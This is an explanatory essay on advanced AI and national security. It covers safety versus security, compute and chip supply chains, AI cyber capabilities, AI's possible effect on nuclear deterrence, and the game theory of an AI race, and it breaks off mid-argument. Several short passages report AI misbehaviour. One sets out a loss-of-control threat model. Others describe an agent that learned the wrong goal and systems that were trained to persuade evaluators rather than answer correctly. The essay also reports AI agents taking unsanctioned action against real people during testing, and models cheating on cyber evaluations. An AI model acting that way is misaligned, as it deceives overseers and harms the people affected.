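# Advanced AI, National Security and Technical Safety

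## How AI safety and national security differ and where they meet

States expect the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to increase their own economic and military power and that of their rivals, which makes AI a national security concern. AI safety is a separate concern, which arises because the people who build these models cannot fully predict or control what the models will do. People in both fields watch the same companies and often the same events, but they start from different questions. A good deal of confusion in policy debates comes from treating these questions as one.

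Technical safety is work to make AI systems do what their makers intend, resist misuse and stay under human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes this research as defining a system's purpose, building the system, assessing whether it works as specified, and controlling it. Engineers call the assessment step "verification", but in arms control that word refers to the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

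National security analysts assess whether an adversary can harm the country or gain power over it. They can assess a missile, a port or an AI model this way, and the answer depends on who holds it and what they want. A model that does exactly what its makers intend is a success for technical safety, but it may still be a serious national security problem if its makers work for a hostile state. A model that quietly corrupts a hospital's records has failed on safety even if no adversary is involved.

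*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. This catches accidental errors but does nothing against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. A defence against chance can fail completely against someone who adapts to it, so a model's good record in ordinary use is little evidence of how it will hold up under attack.

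Lin and colleagues put unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security, but common usage doesn't always follow this division. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, counts malicious use among the risks it covers. "Security" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the security of the AI system, the laboratory or the state. The essay *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* reasonably warns that if the term comes to mean mainly the protection of laboratories from hostile states, weaknesses inside the models may get less attention. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out, so translators of Chinese policy documents have to choose between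 the two.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by having it write malicious code. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system fails, for instance by inventing a fact or writing faulty software that someone then relies on. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The remedies differ and can work against each other. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully should make accidents rarer, but it also makes the model more useful to someone who intends harm.

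Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more strictly, for scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require a system to have the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Newcomers will probably find the propensity hardest to believe, because it can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching that spot as much as collecting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators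 that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause such a scenario, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

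People who work in national security tend to look at misuse first. *AI and the Future of National Security*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reports that 72% of those it surveyed between April and July 2026 placed adversarial misuse among their top three threats. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority also saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so the results warrant some caution. Even so, they suggest that security officials and safety researchers share some concerns.

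### How each helps and hinders the other

A safety failure can become a security threat. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in July 2026 that AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions on computers, had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during testing. A target of such action has little way of knowing whether it comes from a hostile state or from a test that has gone wrong.

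In other cases a security measure protects safety, and the usual example is guarding model weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors them. They are discussing deliberate release, but the same points apply to stolen weights. Ordinary computer security that prevents such theft therefore also protects safety.

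It is less clear how much guarding a model's weights helps. AISI found that recent models with openly released weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models (the most capable of their time) from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Guarding weights therefore seems more likely to delay rivals by months than to deny them a capability permanently, at least if open releases keep up their pace.

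The aims of AI safety and national security sometimes conflict. A laboratory that keeps its training methods secret from a rival's intelligence service also hides them from outside researchers who might find a flaw. But openness does help attackers. Lin and colleagues give the example of transparency that lets engineers debug a system but also exposes its vulnerabilities. Longer testing before a release also gives competitors more time to catch up. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists speed versus caution among the strategic dilemmas of the race between the leading AI powers.

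Specialists from the two fields have begun to work together on such problems. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on five workshops that brought together experts in AI safety and experts in deterring the use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

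### The main actors

The United States and China are the leading AI powers, but in both countries companies build most of the frontier models. The best-known American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A government that regards AI as a national asset therefore has to work largely through firms with their own customers and investors.

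Governments have set up technical bodies to find out what the firms' models can do. The British government's AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute, has tested frontier systems since November 2023 in what its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls "domains critical to national security and public safety". Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the two jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces export controls, including those on AI chips.

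The chip makers matter as much as the laboratories. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Nvidia, an American designer, accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google and China's Huawei also design their own chips. Most laboratories own few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

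### Compute and how to count it

Training sets a model's weights. In the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model for particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Recent systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more processing but improves results on hard problems. Chips therefore remain valuable after training ends, and a state that stole a model's weights but had few chips could run only a few copies of it.

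"Compute" means the processing capacity used to train and run models, or the total number of operations performed. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. It is easy to confuse a total, in FLOP, with a speed, in FLOP per second. The two are related as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of running time × fraction of peak speed achieved

All else being equal, a thousand chips running for a hundred days perform as many operations as ten thousand chips running for ten days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an international agreement could set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. A limit on speed alone would let a developer reach any total by running its chips for longer.

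Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversions approximate and most accurate for training, where processing speed is usually the bottleneck. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts their power demand at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption.

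Compute attracts so much policy attention partly because people can count it. Better algorithms and skilled researchers also drive progress, but a departing employee can carry an algorithm in their head, and what a research team knows is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects that draw electricity, and they come from a handful of companies. Epoch AI can estimate the world's stock from sellers' earnings, analysts' research and press reports. The estimates are incomplete (the figures for China leave out smuggled chips), and a chip count measures only inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may require less compute over time, in which case the same number of chips would do more.

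Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. The logic needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, with 50%, 33% and 18% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to SamMobile (2026). TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025. This concentration may not last. China's CXMT raised its share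 of the market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, though ordinary DRAM is easier to make than the high-bandwidth kind.

### What models can do in late 2026

Cyberattack is the AI capability that bears most directly on both AI safety and national security, and testers have measured it fairly closely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the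 attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Newer models have gone further. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

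None of these results show that a model can succeed against a well-defended target. AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score can partly reflect a loophole in the test. But AISI also lowers scores by capping the processing a model may use on each of its shorter tasks. Without the cap, success rates rise so high that AISI can no longer calculate a task length.

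## Strategic stability and what advanced AI could do to nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what strong states can demand of weaker ones. A government that attacks a nuclear-armed rival, or pushes it too hard, risks nuclear retaliation. Using the threat of retaliation to discourage an attack is called nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) observe in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get its way with either. A country that leads in AI will face the same limit unless AI breaks deterrence, in which case that country could threaten its rivals with little fear of retaliation.

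### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability means that no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more arms. Analysts call the first condition "crisis stability" and the second "arms-race stability".

Arms-race stability and crisis stability can each exist without the other. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads per missile, and a treaty stops both from building more. They aren't in an arms race, but a crisis between them would be very dangerous, because an attacker could aim two warheads at each of its rival's silos using only 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Now suppose instead that both states hide their missiles so well that neither can find the other's, but one starts building a missile shield. Neither has a reason to strike first, but the state without a shield will probably build more missiles to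 overwhelm its rival's.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats crisis stability as the core of strategic stability. In a stable situation, two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first. Stability doesn't guarantee peace, because they may still decide to fight over something they consider vital. It also doesn't require equal arsenals, since a state with 200 missiles that nobody can find is safer from a disarming strike than a state with 2,000 parked in the open. Good relations aren't necessary either. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for decades, but for most of that time neither could expect to disarm the other.

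Diplomats have recently used the term much more loosely. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts. The American account was mostly about trade and investment. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, took the phrase to include keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". Taiwan is central to those interests, but the American fact sheet did not mention it. According to Tracking People’s Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, Chinese scholars argue that strategic stability must now cover politics, economics, technology and supply chains as well as nuclear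 weapons. Used this way, the term describes the whole relationship, which could improve while the nuclear balance got worse.

### Second-strike capability

Crisis stability between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, a first strike is suicidal. To protect this capability, the United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that can leave their bases and hide.

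In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take this capability away from a rival. An attacker could destroy the weapons before the rival fires them, disable the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Destroying all the weapons is hard because even a very high success rate can leave many of them. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 200 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

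| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed for 20 survivors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | less than one in a billion | 200 |
| 0.99 | 2 | about 13% | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | about 82% | 20,000 |

An attacker that destroys nine launchers out of ten still faces 20 missiles, so it must be able to destroy nearly all of them before a first strike becomes tempting. At that point, raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a very large difference. The last column shows why better tracking can start an arms race. A defender that responded only by building more launchers would need ten times as many each time the attacker cut its failure rate to a tenth. Making its launchers harder to find would usually work better.

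A real attack would probably violate the assumption of independence, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software to find all the launchers. In an extreme case, the tracking system works perfectly nine times out of ten and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, and 20 still survive on average, but there is now a 90% chance that none survives and a 10% chance that all 200 do. An attacker therefore needs to know both the average success rate and whether failures would happen separately or all at once, and it can hardly learn the second without attacking.

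An attacker has even less room for error against submarines. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, so a single survivor is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

### The argument that an AI lead endangers deterrence

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American think tank, made an early version of this argument in 2018. As Army Technology reported, they suggested that better sensors could let countries find and destroy submarines and mobile missiles, and that AI could disrupt the basis of nuclear deterrence by 2040. They also thought AI might improve stability in the long term by making intelligence more accurate and leaders less likely to misread their rivals.

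AI could help with tracking because satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts already produce more data than analysts can get through. Some of the training data is public, since China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing. A model that recognises them could greatly shrink the area an attacker must search and bombard. At sea, a model could combine faint signals from different sensors, such as a submarine's sound, the disturbance its steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and its wake on the surface. Horowitz adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give early warning of submarines heading for the open ocean.

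A more recent version of the argument is mainly about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, reasons roughly as follows:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI will be able to do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware.
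2. This work accounts for so much of the cost that the leading country's costs will fall about tenfold, while its rival's stay where they are.
3. The leader will then be able to afford everything that a disarming strike requires, and to build it quickly.
4. The rival will not be able to build countermeasures in time.
5. The leader will therefore be able to destroy its rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

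This is a forecast, and the tenfold figure deserves particular scrutiny. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and launching the product. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching to fall three- to fivefold.

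Some of that cost may well fall. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand, and much of the difference pays for engineering and testing. He expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the price. But cheaper design won't reduce the cost of propellant, raw materials or welders' wages, and Pimpale's forecast doesn't rely on better robots. A tenfold cut therefore seems possible for some components but optimistic for whole systems.

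The size of the cut matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the ratio would reverse. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could regain the advantage with cheap decoys.

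Pimpale expects that if costs fell far enough, the leader would pursue several large projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, to detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order a strike.

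In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of counterforce strike. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. It would also have to strike before the defender could respond. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a counterstrike. Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground would shoot down any missiles launched by the surviving forces.

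Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years from the time a country had a sufficient AI lead, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building, and China's costs would fall too. The argument therefore depends on the lead growing. Pimpale thinks it could, because stronger AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. But he accepts that physical experiments would limit the pace of military research. For instance, if experiments take up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most five times faster.

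### Physical and practical limits

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. Submarines are probably the biggest obstacle. Seawater blocks most radar and radio signals, so navies search for them mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts and other noises mask. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. The satellites Pimpale describes might detect some of them for a time, but he concedes that only underwater drones could track them consistently. AI may give such drones the autonomy they lack, but Winter-Levy points out that most also have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

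Mobile launchers are easier to find, but their owners can protect them cheaply with measures such as covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving faster. A launcher that moves at 40 km/h for 15 minutes after its last sighting could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. Doubling its speed to 80 km/h quadruples that area. These measures do not protect a launcher in its garrison, so a government that fears a surprise attack would have to keep some of its launchers moving in peacetime.

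After a first strike, the attacker's missile defence has to stop only the missiles that survived. According to Pimpale, the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If 20 missiles survive, each with one warhead, and the defence fires two interceptors at each, about four warheads get through on average. The chance of stopping them all is about 1%. If only two missiles survive, the defence can fire 22 interceptors at each and will almost certainly stop both. A modest missile defence could therefore be very useful to an attacker that had already destroyed nearly all of its opponent's missiles.

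But this calculation leaves out decoys. If each of the two missiles also released ten decoys that the defence could not tell from warheads, it would again have only two interceptors for each object. The chance that at least one warhead got through would be about 36%. AI might learn to recognise decoys, though rivals have a strong incentive to hide or falsify the training data it would need. A state could also avoid the shield altogether. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance.

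Disabling a rival's communications may be the most uncertain of these possibilities. Some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Cyberattacks are harder to assess, because outsiders don't know what weaknesses these secret networks have, and AI models have become much better at such attacks since Winter-Levy and Lalwani wrote their article. But attackers would probably need lasting access to some of the world's best-protected networks, and discovery could provoke the war they hoped to win. An attack that only delayed the response might still help the attacker by giving it time to destroy more weapons.

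All these components would have to work together the first time, and the attacker could not rehearse against real targets without alarming its rival. Fearon considers this a fundamental obstacle. AI might produce better simulations, but nobody could easily tell whether they were better or misleading. He also notes that even a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could not predict a choice a general makes by tossing a coin in private. A submarine commander could choose a route the same way.

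AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of missile submarines, and fake images inserted into satellite feeds. Geist warned in 2018 that AI could expose retaliatory forces, but he has since emphasised that it could help hide them. He argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so enable deterrence to hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

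These objections are strongest if AI improves gradually enough for defenders to respond. Some historical evidence suggests they would. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviets were slow to adapt, but it never became good enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, however, that a very rapid rise in AI capabilities could change the assessment. The main disagreement is therefore about whether one country could gain a large lead and turn it into working hardware before its rivals adapted, and a lead of a few months seems far too short for that.

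### Why fear of a disarming strike is dangerous even if the strike would fail

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its real state. Leaders who expect a rival to become able to destroy their second-strike capability might attack first, or try to sabotage the rival's AI project before that happens, even if their capability would have survived.

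They might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. If the leaders of the state with 200 launchers believe that an attacker would destroy each one with probability 0.9, they can wait to find out whether a warning is real, since about 20 launchers should survive. If they believe the probability is 0.999, they think there is an 82% chance of losing all 200. They will then be strongly tempted to fire on the warning, even if their estimate of the attacker's ability is far too high.

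Launch on warning is dangerous because warnings can be false and there is little time to judge them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz notes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani write that frightened states might also build more warheads, reduce the number of steps needed to launch, or let the crews of mobile launchers decide when to fire, so that there are fewer communications for a rival to intercept. Each of these steps can make retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

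On this point Pimpale agrees with his critics. He expects states would enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning well before anyone finished building the satellites and interceptors. Fear of these systems could therefore cause harm years before the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful about claiming that AI will produce a decisive weapon, because rivals may believe them.

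The Modern War Institute essay points out that uncertainty about the nuclear balance may encourage states to build more arms but also make them less willing to strike first. An attacker that can't tell real submarines from decoys has a good reason to wait. But its rival can't know the attacker has these doubts, and may still prepare for an attack.

Fear can also lead a state to rely on AI that isn't ready. There have been too few nuclear attacks to train an early-warning model on real examples, so developers would have to use simulated data, and the model might fail when something unexpected happened. Officers might also trust the model too readily. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike capability to be less likely to take such risks. States that doubt their ability to retaliate have more reason to accept a fast but unreliable system, although an error could start the war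 they want to deter.

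## First-mover advantage and the incentive to race

The disarming strike that Pimpale describes would require one country to get far ahead of its rivals in AI. A government that believes such a lead is possible has a reason to hurry, and so do its rivals once they realise what it believes. They may all end up racing even though each would prefer that they all went slowly.

### What counts as a decisive lead

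A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to overcome all its rivals and prevent them from recovering. People who talk about winning the AI race often mean something much smaller. A commercial lead means a company sells more than its competitors. A benchmark lead means a model has the highest score on a standard test, which it may lose when the next model comes out. A temporary military edge lets a state fight or bargain better until its rivals catch up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

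First-mover advantage is a broader term for whatever a country gains by developing a technology first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes influence over technical standards, access to new markets and military advantage among the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. The first country to build AGI might make a great deal of money from it without being able to dictate terms to other countries.

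For a lead in AI to become decisive, four things must hold:

1. The lead compounds, so that being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead.
2. Rivals cannot copy what the leader has done.
3. The leader can turn better AI into usable power before its rivals respond.
4. The leader controls its own system.

If a lead compounds, it will probably be because AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but is seven months behind, which is Pimpale's estimate for China. When the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the pace of research, the rival needs another seven months to reach that point, and in that time the leader makes 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays seven months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If research became ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress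 at the old pace, so even a short lead could become much more valuable.

Copying weakens the first-mover advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Someone who steals a finished AI model gets the results of years of research without repeating the work.

Turning AI into power also takes time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A design for a better interceptor is no use until a factory has built thousands of them. An AI lead might produce results much sooner in cyberattacks, which need no factory, but a successful cyberattack would rarely prevent a large state from recovering. Katzke and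 Futerman add that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way to stop it retaliating.

Control may be the hardest condition to combine with compounding. Methods that keep one model under control may fail on a far more capable one, and very fast progress would leave little time to develop new methods. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the leader lost control of a superintelligence, the system itself could end up dominant.

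Governments will act on their beliefs about these conditions, correct or not. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual processes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race. They recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient.

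### The race as a game between two states

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two equally capable states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

- If both hold back, each gets 60.
- If one races alone, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20, unless there is a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the racer expects 100(1 − *p*) and its rival expects 20(1 − *p*).
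- If both race, each has an equal chance of getting 100 or 20, which averages 60. If the probability of catastrophe in a two-sided race is *q*, each expects 60(1 − *q*).

Presumably *q* is larger than *p*, since two states under pressure are more likely to cut corners than one. The table shows what a state expects for four pairs of values.

| *p* | *q* | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone | Type of game |
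|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 42 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 24 | 10 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 90 | 60 | 12 | 18 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 6 | 10 | Holding back is always better |

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 90 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 42 instead of 18 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 42, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back won't solve it because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

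With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, racing against a cautious rival yields only 50, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. But a joint race is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 24 by racing and 10 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because each state has to decide how far it trusts the other.

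The game changes at the point where racing alone has the same payoff as joint restraint, which is when 100(1 − *p*) = 60, or *p* = 0.4. Two states with the same weapons, ambitions and mutual dislike would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they both put *p* at 0.3, but could sustain restraint if they both put it at 0.5. Which game they are in therefore depends partly on their beliefs about technical safety.

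In the game of chicken, a two-sided race is so dangerous that a state should hold back if its rival is certain to race. Each state therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, but if both commit to racing, both get their worst outcome. The last row of the table is the only case in which holding back is better whatever the rival does.

Restraint is fragile if the two states disagree about the risk, so convincing one government of the danger is not enough. Suppose one thinks *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, while the other thinks *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.3. The optimist will race in any case. The pessimist, if it knows this, will also race, because it prefers 24 to 10.

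Safety research can also leave both states worse off. Suppose both are holding back, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, and then new techniques cut *p* to 0.3 and *q* to 0.4. Racing alone now gives an expected 70, so both states race, and each expects 36 instead of 60. If they had already been racing, the same techniques would have raised what each expects from 24 to 36. If the techniques removed the risk entirely, each state would expect 60 from a race, the same as from restraint. Partial progress on safety is therefore most worrying when it makes a government confident enough to race but leaves a substantial chance of catastrophe.

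These results also depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. The payoff of 0 makes it only somewhat worse than losing the race, which seems too mild for human extinction. If catastrophe counts as −100, racing alone stops being attractive at *p* = 0.2 instead of 0.4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. It concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest if governments consider loss of control costly enough. A reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely or not very costly can use the same model to explain why states will race. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that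 it is safe.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage. They accept this assumption from those who want the United States to race, and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
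2. States know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence will therefore fear for its survival, and may attack before the project is finished.
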